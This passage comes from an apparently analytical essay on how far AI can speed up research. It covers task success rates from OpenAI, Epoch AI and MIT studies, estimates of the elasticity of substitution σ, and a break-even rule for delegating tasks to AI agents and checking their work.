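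Kremer analyses a version of production in which workers catch mistakes early. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas and another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. In this version, the most skilled people work on the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most accumulated work. Research doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because a badly chosen question or a mismeasured variable can pass every intermediate check, so skill may be at least as valuable at the beginning.

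Some projects need only one success. A team looking for a compound that blocks a protein can tolerate thousands of failed candidates. A method that works only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. In this kind of search, more attempts can make up for a lower success rate. If AI makes attempts ten times cheaper and halves their success rate, the same budget produces five times as many successes.

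The attempts have to be independent, though, and with AI they often won't be. A system that misunderstands what a census variable means will probably misunderstand it again on the next run. If it gets the same 70% of datasets right every time and the other 30% wrong, a hundred attempts at each dataset are no better than one. Demirer and colleagues assume that attempts fail independently, which makes their chains look more attractive than they would be with such a system.

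Someone must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded. Twenty independent tests of an effect that does not exist have a 64% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. A laboratory that reruns its analysis until something looks significant will produce false findings faster with automation.

Finally, some attempts are too expensive to repeat. Rerunning a program that crashed takes seconds, but a failed late-stage drug trial can waste years of work and leave the company without the money for another. Kremer's multiplication is therefore a good guide to such trials but a poor one to program crashes.

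## Which research tasks AI can and cannot yet do

A laboratory can apply any of these formulas only if it knows which steps AI does well, and this is hard to guess. A system that proves theorems may fail at something that looks much simpler, such as laying out a readable chart. Researchers use the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks of similar apparent difficulty that it does badly.

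The term "jagged frontier" dates from 2023, and the blog post *Jagged Frontiers converge* credits it to Ethan Mollick, a business school professor. That year, Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4, then the strongest public model. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants worked faster and better with it than without it. On a business problem chosen to be just beyond its abilities, those who had it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and so are those particular limits, but users would be prone to the same mistake with any model whose weaknesses are hard to see.

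Newer evidence suggests that AI progress is smoother. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compares two patterns of progress. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, while in a rising tide it gets somewhat better at almost everything. The MIT FutureTech group took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET that involve text, wrote up to two concrete examples of each, and gave every example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 means that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

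About 60% of the answers scored at least 7. Half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The predicted success rate was only 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues conclude that progress looks much more like gradual improvement across many tasks than sudden jumps on a few.

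This conflicts less with a jagged frontier than it seems to. The rising tide describes how success changes with task length and over time, while jaggedness concerns differences in success among tasks that look equally hard. If length hardly predicts failure, something else must explain why 40% of the answers fell short, and a manager who hands over only the short tasks will still see many unexpected failures. Success varied with the kind of work, from an average of 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for the written side of installation, maintenance and repair.

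The study is also weaker evidence about research than its size suggests. Mertens and colleagues tested only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, which excluded the least promising work. The raters judged whether a manager would accept an answer, and a manager may well accept a tidy report with a wrong number in it.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

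Epoch AI ran a more direct test by giving AI systems tasks that its own employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For each task, it judges models and employees by the same list of things that good work must get right. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. In October 2026 the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

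That doesn't put them 65% of the way to automation, and someone still has to find and fix each mistake. Hong and colleagues suspect the models get the easier items on each list first, and they say Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it.

In a second round in November, Hong tested six models, and none met the standard for employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general capability. On the task of analysing a data centre, two Claude models met the lower standard that Epoch AI sets for contractors.

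Unlike most evidence on research, these tests have the strength of using a standard that people have to meet to keep their jobs. But they cover only one small organisation that writes about AI, and a chemist's or historian's tasks might give quite different scores. The averages also leave out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI removed because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. The organisation now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI removes tasks once AI masters them, the average describes only the work that is still difficult, and it could stay at 65% for years while the list of remaining tasks shrinks.

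### OpenAI's success rates

The largest body of evidence on real research tasks comes from OpenAI, which tracks what happens when its researchers hand work to agents. In its November report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

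These rates fall with length much faster than those in the MIT study. In October, the agents' rate was 11 percentage points lower in the longer band than in the shorter one, for tasks roughly twice as long. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted, doubling a task's length lowers the rate by about two points. They suggest that a steep slope may reflect many steps that each depend on the one before. Research code fits that description better than most office documents do, and Mertens and colleagues note that METR had earlier found a similarly steep decline on software and research tasks. The tide may therefore describe office work in general well but research poorly.

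Success is hard to count because nobody grades research sessions as passed or failed. OpenAI said in September that an AI agent classified the sessions by the estimated time a person would have needed. The results cover only tasks whose outcomes could be determined. The November comparison used an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

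Leaving out uncertain cases can change the measured success rate substantially. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, the classifier can establish the outcome of 60, and 28 of those succeeded. The published rate would be 47%. If only 8 of the other 40 succeeded, the true rate is 36%, and if 32 did, it is 60%. The lower figure seems more likely, since the tasks without a clear outcome probably include many that call for judgment, such as deciding what an odd result means, and these are much harder to classify than a program that either runs or crashes.

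Success rates also depend on whether they include tasks completed with human help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed human intervention, whereas the November rates count only successes without any. If an agent finishes 70 tasks out of 100, 40 of them after a researcher has corrected its course, its success rate is 70% with assisted tasks included and 30% without them. Both rates are correct, but a laboratory that plans to leave its agents running overnight needs the rate for unassisted work.

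The comparison over time is also hard to interpret because the researchers chose the tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that both stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could explain the rise. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If easy tasks make up 26% of what researchers delegate in March and 72% in October, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, as OpenAI reported.

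Delegation can also hide progress, because people give better agents harder work. The success rate may then stay the same even though the agents do far more. There is some evidence of this in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which studied users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The share of individual users who had asked it to do at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI also found that its own researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of the effect, because some three-hour tasks are much harder than others. It is therefore unclear whether the doubling since March overstates or understates how much the agents improved, though it would be odd if none of it was real. Giving every new model the same tasks would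 settle this, but someone would have to grade all the results by hand.

### From the question to the paper

OpenAI says that its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of the text its agents write, but that share would be small even if agents made every decision, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the project's code takes thousands of lines. Researchers' opinions are better evidence of the agents' limits. Those whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", The Rundown AI reports.

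Reading seems easier to hand over. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI does not know of another human-run channel that took up the questions. Evidently researchers now have agents read the code and documentation for them. Summarising published papers is a text task like those in the MIT study, and if it is typical of them, a manager would accept the result roughly seven times in ten. However, a literature review can look complete even if it misses the one decisive paper, so a manager may accept an inadequate review.

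Evidence on whether AI can come up with research ideas is changing quickly. When OpenAI asked its researchers about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with those ideas. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. These attributions are from memory, and it may be hard to say whose idea something was after a week of discussing a problem with an agent. In Epoch AI's October test, models came up with promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

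AI does much better when someone else has supplied the question. Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), and an unreleased OpenAI model has produced hundreds of manuscripts in mathematics. There are decades of evidence that a famous open problem is worth solving. Someone starting a new project has to judge without such evidence whether it deserves three months of work, and researchers say agents do this badly.

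Designing an experiment involves many small choices that are easy to get wrong. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and had to limit how much text each could produce. It set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs were cut off before giving an answer. A person could easily make the same mistake, but most would notice that a fifth of the data was missing, raise the limit and run the experiment again.

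Coding is the daily research task in which AI use has advanced furthest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an analysis of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository, in which language models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days had changes estimated to total more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Some of those days may be ones on which an engineer submitted a week's work, but that was just as true in 2025, so the increase is more informative than the 8% figure itself.

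AI's success rate varies widely across coding tasks. From August to mid-October, agents at OpenAI succeeded without help on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The low figure might be because such code has to be fast as well as correct, though researchers may also have kept the simple serving jobs for themselves.

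Over the same period, the agents' success rate at monitoring training runs was 79%. Epoch AI's list of research tasks defines monitoring as watching a run in progress, catching problems and getting the run back on course. The work is tedious and mostly involves checking whether numbers fall as they should, which suits AI because it doesn't get bored. Whether 79% is enough depends on how the agents fail in the other cases, since a false alarm wastes a few minutes but a missed fault may waste days of expensive computing. AI can now do most of the work in some repairs without a person. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

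Analysis involves both calculation and interpretation, and poor interpretation can lead to wrong conclusions even when the calculations are correct. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at tasks involving judgment. In its pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra treated missing answers as a key finding about what the other models could do. The arithmetic may have been perfect, but the answers were missing because GPT-6 Astra itself had cut off 22% of the runs. In the November round, the models also had trouble picking out the most important findings.

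AI similarly fails at writing and presentation when it has to decide what to leave out. When Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic and given many examples of Epoch AI's style, it put so much information into one chart that the chart communicated very little. A human designer given the same task produced a clean, simple one. Epoch AI now partly automates its basic charts, which don't require this choice because someone has already decided what they should show. The models also can't be relied on to catch the problem, since in November they preferred their own output to better work by people.

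Some AI systems can carry out a whole research project. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own figures, agents were completing only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided a month after the announcement, so "can carry out" means that the intern sometimes succeeds. Outside the companies, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for a piece of original academic research, and Mowshowitz calls the result interesting and useful. Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A single good paper shows that AI can complete a whole project, but we can't tell how often it succeeds without a count of the bad papers.

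### Why an average score is not an automation share

Using a score such as 65% or 46% as the automation share in the formula would be a large mistake, because the same average score can correspond to very different shares. Suppose a model averages 80% across the ten tasks of a research project. If it gets 80% of the way on every task and a person has to redo what is wrong each time, AI performs none of the tasks alone and the share is zero. If it does eight tasks perfectly and fails at the other two, and all ten used to take equally long, the share is 80%, and under Amdahl's law research could speed up at most fivefold. If the two failed tasks used to take half of everyone's time, the limit is twofold.

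Epoch AI rated each of the sixty-odd research tasks on its list by how much of the work AI does. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from beginning to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts under close direction and a person combines them. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective.

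Anthropic used the scale to measure how much of its research AI leads. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. One weakness of this method is that it relies on Claude to judge its own usefulness. The result also depends heavily on the level at which AI is counted as leading the work.

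| Lowest level that counts as automated | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 | Ceiling on output if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (AI works alone) | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (AI leads, a person supervises) | 26% | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 3 (AI does large parts) | Over 90% | Over 10 | Over 100 |

The bottom row is certainly too high, because people still spend plenty of time on tasks at level 3. The top row is too low, because a task that needs only a brief approval at the end takes much less human time than it used to. Epoch AI's rule for splitting tasks could help, since a level-3 task is usually two or three smaller tasks, some of which AI does and some of which it doesn't. A finer list would show how much of the old working time each one took. Until someone makes such a list, Anthropic's figures are compatible with almost any ceiling.

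Benchmarks add another difficulty because whoever builds one decides what goes into the average. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately ignore how much of the economy each field represents. This is reasonable for comparing models, but the weights do not reflect how researchers spent their time before AI. Hong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks also include only work that is easy to grade. Choosing a research question then has no weight in the average, even though it keeps its full weight in the formula and may set the upper limit.

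A single overall score can lead a laboratory to choose the wrong model. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Epoch AI's general index with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separated the scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A group that mostly writes software might have been better off with Fable 5.1.

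Finally, researchers can change the list of tasks to suit AI. The essay *On Jaggedness* applies O-ring reasoning to agents, and its author expects people to avoid the steps AI does poorly by building new workflows from steps it does very well. For example, a laboratory might replace one carefully judged experiment with a thousand standard ones that an agent can run and score. The laboratory's automation share would then rise even if no model had improved on any benchmark. Whether its research improved would depend on how well the thousand experiments replaced the one.

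## How far automated work can stand in for human work

No one has yet measured the elasticity σ, which describes how well extra AI work on some research tasks makes up for a shortage of human work on others. In Jones's formula, automating 90% of tasks can raise output to at most about 27 times its original level if σ is 0.3, and 100,000 times if σ is 0.8. Without a direct measurement, forecasters use elasticities that economists have estimated for coauthors, computing power and factories.

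### Two ways to estimate an elasticity

The direct way to measure σ is to change one input and see how output changes. Suppose a project depends equally on sequencing and analysis, and a laboratory doubles its sequencing without changing its analysis. If output rises by 41%, σ is 1, and if it rises by 33%, σ is 0.5. But laboratories rarely change one thing at a time, and a little luck could easily hide the difference between 33% and 41%.

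The other way to measure σ uses prices. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year each on researchers and computing. The price of computing then halves, while wages and the total budget stay the same. The laboratory's new split of spending between researchers and computing reveals σ.

| New spending on computing | New spending on researchers | Computing per researcher | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.83 million | $1.17 million | 1.4 times as much | 0.5 |
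| $1 million | $1 million | 2 times as much | 1 |
| $1.33 million | $0.67 million | 4 times as much | 2 |

When the price of computing halves relative to researchers' wages, computing per researcher rises by a factor of 2^σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is below 1, computing's share of the budget falls, as in Baumol's cost disease.

This method assumes that the laboratory spends its money sensibly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a firm's spending reflects what the firm believes each input is worth, and the firm may be wrong. Other changes can also look like a response to prices. If researchers learn to use computers better, their employer may pay them more and buy more computers for reasons unrelated to the price of computing.

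### Coauthors and computing power

Jones mostly uses σ = 0.5 (θ = −1), a value that comes from people working with other people. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) fitted a formula like Jones's to teams in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They rated each team member by how often other researchers cited that person's work, then compared these ratings with the citations to the team's joint work. If one member's work typically gets 10 citations and another's gets 40, the harmonic average predicts 16 for their joint paper, while the arithmetic average predicts 25. Jones reports that θ appeared to be negative in every field, with a median of about −1.

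However, a weak coauthor may not hold back a paper the way a slow task holds back a project. A famous scientist might help a student with a minor paper and save the best ideas for stronger colleagues. The joint paper would then do about as well as the student's other work, even if the student didn't hold it back. Jones reasonably argues that the same analytical principles apply to machines, but nobody has tested whether the number also holds for them.

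Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied the role of computing power in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, using AI models for image classification and object detection published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated how much computing each model had used, and trained a neural network to rate its researchers' "human capital" from their publication records. They measured output as the model's improvement over the earlier models that researchers used for comparison. Across both kinds of model, 1% more computing was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. The estimates of σ were all close to 1, and were slightly higher for the tasks with the most data.

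At these rates, giving the same researchers a thousand times as much computing would speed up progress only about threefold.

The tight cluster is also less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation uses an approximation that works best when σ is close to 1 and may be poor at detecting a much lower value. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit. They expect their findings to hold in other fields, but labelled pictures are plentiful, while a biologist may need months to obtain one protein structure. The computers in this study were also training image models, which is quite different from choosing the next experiment or reading the literature for a researcher.

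### One set of data, two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied the price method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to find out whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back AI research if AI provided unlimited thinking. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Treating computing power as the input gave an elasticity of σ = 2.58, which makes computing power an excellent substitute for staff. Treating large experiments as the input gave σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that staff and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

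The two answers differ because the companies' largest models kept growing. An experiment near the scale of those models needs far more computing than it did ten years ago, so it can become more expensive even as computing gets cheaper. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was relative to wages, a company buys 100 times as much research computing per researcher, and its largest training run also becomes 100 times as big.

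| Input | Price relative to wages | Amount per researcher | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Falls to a tenth | Rises a hundredfold | 2 |
| Experiments near the scale of the largest models | Rises tenfold | Unchanged | 0 |

Both rows describe the same purchases. In the top row, the company responds to a lower price by buying much more. In the bottom row, it keeps buying the same number of experiments despite a much higher price, as if it couldn't do without them.

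Neither version is satisfactory. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the computing-power version. But if that version were right, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should have made no difference, and it reversed the result. The large-experiments version depends heavily on a guess. The companies do not publish how much they spend on research computing, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

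Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, though the definitions may not match. A wrong ratio would distort the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

Whitfill and Wu also tried several variations, including dropping the early years, using only DeepMind's data and allowing for other influences on wages. The large-experiments version never gave a value above 0.13. The computing-power version stayed well above 1, except when they calculated computing prices differently, which gave 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar in every case. However, a value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes, although 0.89 is not statistically distinguishable from 1. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that now includes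 Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that σ is near zero. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world can run fewer experiments near that scale than it could ten years ago. If progress required these experiments in fixed proportion to other inputs, it should have slowed. This is a good argument against σ = 0, but it doesn't rule out a moderate value such as 0.5, since the companies also hired many more researchers. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), it is still unclear whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs.

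### What the estimates leave out

Forecasters have also used Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour in US factories is 0.7. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from their later work, and notes that this range applies to traditional capital, not AI.

| Estimate | Inputs | Data | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | People with other people | Research teams in hundreds of fields | About 0.5 in the median field |
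| Besiroglu and colleagues | Computing power with human capital | Image models, 2012–2021 | About 1 |
| Whitfill and Wu | Computing power with staff | Four AI companies, 2014–2024 | 2.58 |
| Whitfill and Wu | Large experiments with staff | Four AI companies, 2014–2024 | About 0 |
| Oberfield and Raval | Physical capital with labour | US manufacturing | 0.7 |

None of these rows compares tasks that AI performs with tasks that people perform, so averaging them would be a mistake. When an economist uses AI to write code, the AI's code may be an almost perfect substitute for human code, which helps explain why the economist hands over that task. But σ in Jones's formula measures how far the extra code makes up for a poorly chosen question, and it may barely do so.

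Experiments also need computing power, which AI thinking can't replace. Tadepalli leaves such bottlenecks out of the model and considers only AI thinking in place of human thinking. An AI company could therefore have a high σ between AI and human work and still have to wait for chips.

Using a single elasticity, σ, for all tasks is a simplification. It implies that coding makes up for a lack of data exactly as well as it makes up for a lack of good questions. In real projects, the elasticity probably differs between pairs of tasks, and a laboratory's output depends most on the pairs that involve whatever is in short supply.

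### The record of past instruments

Jones also makes an argument that doesn't need regressions, by asking whether progress in a whole field took off after a machine became vastly better than people at one important research task. Suppose a field has two equally important tasks and effort on the other one stays the same. A millionfold improvement in one task raises output a thousandfold if σ is 1, but less than doubles it if σ is 0.5. If Jones is right that computers and telescopes brought no such leap in economics or astronomy, σ in those fields is probably below 1. Jones's other example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. It made one step in drug design far more productive without greatly speeding up drug design as a whole.

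The AlphaFold example is weaker than it looks because determining protein structures may be only a small part of drug development. Suppose, for illustration, that it used to take 2% of the effort of developing a drug. With effort on the other steps unchanged, a millionfold improvement in this step would raise output by about a third if σ is 1, and by 2% if σ is 0.5. Drugs take so long to develop that nobody could reliably tell these two outcomes apart only a few years after AlphaFold appeared.

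Calculation in economics is a better test because it took up more of the work. If it used to take a tenth of economists' time and became a billion times as productive, output should have risen almost eightfold at σ = 1, which is hard to believe, but only 11% at σ = 0.5.

However, a billion times as many calculations are not a billion times as useful. When a regression took a week by hand, economists ran only the ones they needed most. As regressions became faster to run, they added robustness checks and then hundreds of variations, many of which hardly matter. If the useful output of the task rose only a thousandfold, σ = 1 would imply that economics merely doubled its output, which isn't obviously wrong. Counting all regressions as equally useful therefore makes σ look lower than it is.

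Measuring spending instead of counting calculations gives conflicting estimates of the elasticity of substitution. The fall in computers' share of US business income suggests an elasticity below 1. At the four AI companies, spending shifted towards computing as it got cheaper, which suggests an elasticity above 1. The second estimate may be too high because it attributes the whole shift to falling prices. Advances in deep learning made each computer more useful to these companies, so they might have bought more even at a constant price.

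We also cannot observe what would have happened without the instruments. If ideas were getting harder to find all along, as Bloom and colleagues concluded, new tools may be a large part of why a field kept up a steady pace. The historical record makes a σ far above 1 hard to defend for research in general, but it barely helps us choose between 0.5 and 0.9.

### From twofold changes to thousandfold ones

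Forethought points out that economists often estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Cheap AI could change the ratio between inputs a thousandfold or more. The next table shows why this is a problem, using two equally important inputs, one of them fixed.

| σ | Output if the other input doubles | If it rises tenfold | If it rises a thousandfold |
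|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |

After a doubling, the outputs for σ = 0.8 and σ = 1 differ by less than 2%, and no one can measure research output that precisely. After a thousandfold increase, they differ almost fourfold. Even a perfect estimate from a doubling might not help, because σ could change as the inputs get further out of balance. Economists assume it is constant largely for mathematical convenience.

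The AI companies are a partial exception. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing used for training has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while recent estimates of staff growth at leading companies are two to three times a year. Over several years, computing per employee has therefore changed by much more than a factor of two. Unfortunately, these data, which have the widest variation, also support two opposite answers.

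Forethought reports that estimates of how easily one input can replace another tend to be higher over the long run than the short run, and it describes an explanation that Chad Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones) suggested in 2003. In the short run, extra workers have to use the existing equipment and methods, so much of their effort is wasted. Over a longer period, firms invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A laboratory that suddenly has unlimited free data analysis will still run the experiments it has booked for this year, but in five years it may have designed experiments that need fewer samples and more analysis.

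Forethought says that an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 describes the whole economy well over long periods, and suggests that fast AI systems might complete the adjustment in days or weeks. That is conceivable for software, but much less so for a laboratory that has to order new equipment or follow patients for two years.

The long-run evidence is also ambiguous. If σ is 1, the shares of income going to labour and capital stay constant, as they roughly have for much of modern history. But Aghion and colleagues found that the shares can also stay constant with σ below 1, provided that machines keep taking over tasks. An apparently high long-run σ may therefore be partly due to a rising automation share. A forecaster who raises both σ and the automation share would then count some of the same improvement twice.

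Forethought also estimates σ by judging whether the speeds that different values imply are plausible. The economic estimates it considers run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If thinking and computing power matter equally, and computing power stays fixed, those values would limit even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers to between about 2 and 100 times today's pace of progress in AI software. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and doubts any limit below 30, because such researchers could design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software. This reasoning gives a σ between about 0.83 and 1.

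It amounts to choosing σ to fit an intuition about a situation no one has observed. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept the lower limit. A better point in the same note is that the economic estimates cover adding more workers, not cleverer ones. The note cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of average. These are only eight people's guesses, but ability may matter more in research than in a washing-machine factory.

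The importance of the disagreement depends on how much AI a laboratory has. The next table applies the formula to a laboratory that has automated 90% of its tasks and moved its staff to the remaining 10%.

| σ | Output at 10 times the AI supply per task | At 100 times | At 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 53 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 74 | 457 | 100,000 |

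When AI produces ten times the original output on its tasks, σ makes no difference, because the staff do the same on theirs and neither kind of work is scarce. At a hundredfold AI supply, total output is still less than three times as high at σ = 0.8 as at σ = 0.3. The ceilings on output differ by a factor of more than 3,000, but a laboratory with σ = 0.8 and a thousandfold AI supply would have reached less than half a per cent of its ceiling. Someone planning for the next year or two might therefore learn more by measuring the AI supply than by arguing about σ.

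### An experiment inside a benchmark

Jones proposes estimating σ with an experiment inside an AI benchmark. The experimenters would choose a research outcome, list the tasks it requires, and vary the work that goes into each one. Jones gives the example of PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine learning papers. It divides the work into 8,316 individually gradable tasks and also measures how well people do and how long they take.

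A simple version might give AI the coding and leave an expert to work out why the results don't match the original paper. Some teams would get one AI attempt at the code and others a hundred. Within each group, some would get one hour of the expert's time and others ten. If the extra attempts raise output by the same proportion however much expert time a team has, σ is about 1. If they mainly help teams with ten hours of expert time, σ is lower, and expert time is the bottleneck.

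The experimenters would have to grade the finished replication separately from its parts. Many benchmarks add up the marks for individual tasks, so a good mark on one fully makes up for a bad mark on another. An experiment that used such a total as its outcome would find perfect substitution whether or not the tasks were really substitutes. Jones notes that this kind of average suits a mathematics exam but not the design of a rocket. Replication also starts with a question that someone else has chosen, so the experiment couldn't show how well extra coding makes up for a bad question.

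Cunningham and colleagues suggest similar experiments within AI companies, which could randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets. This would be expensive, though varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. However, managers can't guess accurately enough for a question about doubling to be useful. If both inputs matter equally, doubling one would raise output by 33% with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and by 41% with σ = 1. A tenfold increase would multiply output by 1.8 or 3.2, a difference a manager might notice.

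Some companies are already changing the mix this drastically. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing devoted to running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. But they found no data on what AI companies spend on running models for research. Even with that data, it would be hard to tell how much of the growth came from lower prices and how much from better AI, because the models also improved during those six months.

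## When checking AI output costs more than it saves

However much AI output a laboratory can get, someone has to describe each task and then verify the result. Verification can take so long that the researcher would have finished sooner without AI.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a task takes a researcher H hours by hand. Delegating it takes I hours of instruction and C hours of checking, and AI succeeds with probability p. After a failure, the researcher does the task by hand. The expected human time is

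I + C + (1 − p)H

Delegation saves time if this is less than H, which simplifies to

I + C < pH

Instruction and checking together must take less time than the success probability times the human time for the task.

For a four-hour task at the 46% success rate that OpenAI estimated for its agents, delegation saves an expected 1.84 hours of work (pH), before subtracting the time spent on instructions and checking. If the instructions take 15 minutes and the check takes 30, the expected total is 2.9 hours, over an hour less than doing the task by hand. If the check takes two hours, the expected total rises to 4.4 hours, and delegation takes longer than doing the task by hand. With 15 minutes of instructions, delegation saves time only if the check takes less than about 95 minutes. At the 23% success rate of March 2026, that limit would have been about 40 minutes.

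Shortening the check from two hours to 30 minutes saves as much time as raising the success rate from 46% to about 84%. Checking also limits the gains from better AI. If the AI never failed but the researcher still spent 45 minutes instructing and checking it, this task would go only about five times as fast.

The rule assumes that the check catches every failure and that a failed attempt saves no work. It also assumes that the researcher's own work contains no errors, which overstates the researcher's reliability.

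### Missed errors and second attempts

Suppose the 30-minute check catches only 80% of failures. Out of 100 tasks, 46 succeed and about 11 failures pass the check, so nearly one in five of the accepted results is wrong. The expected time falls from 2.9 hours to 2.5 because nobody redoes the failures the check missed.

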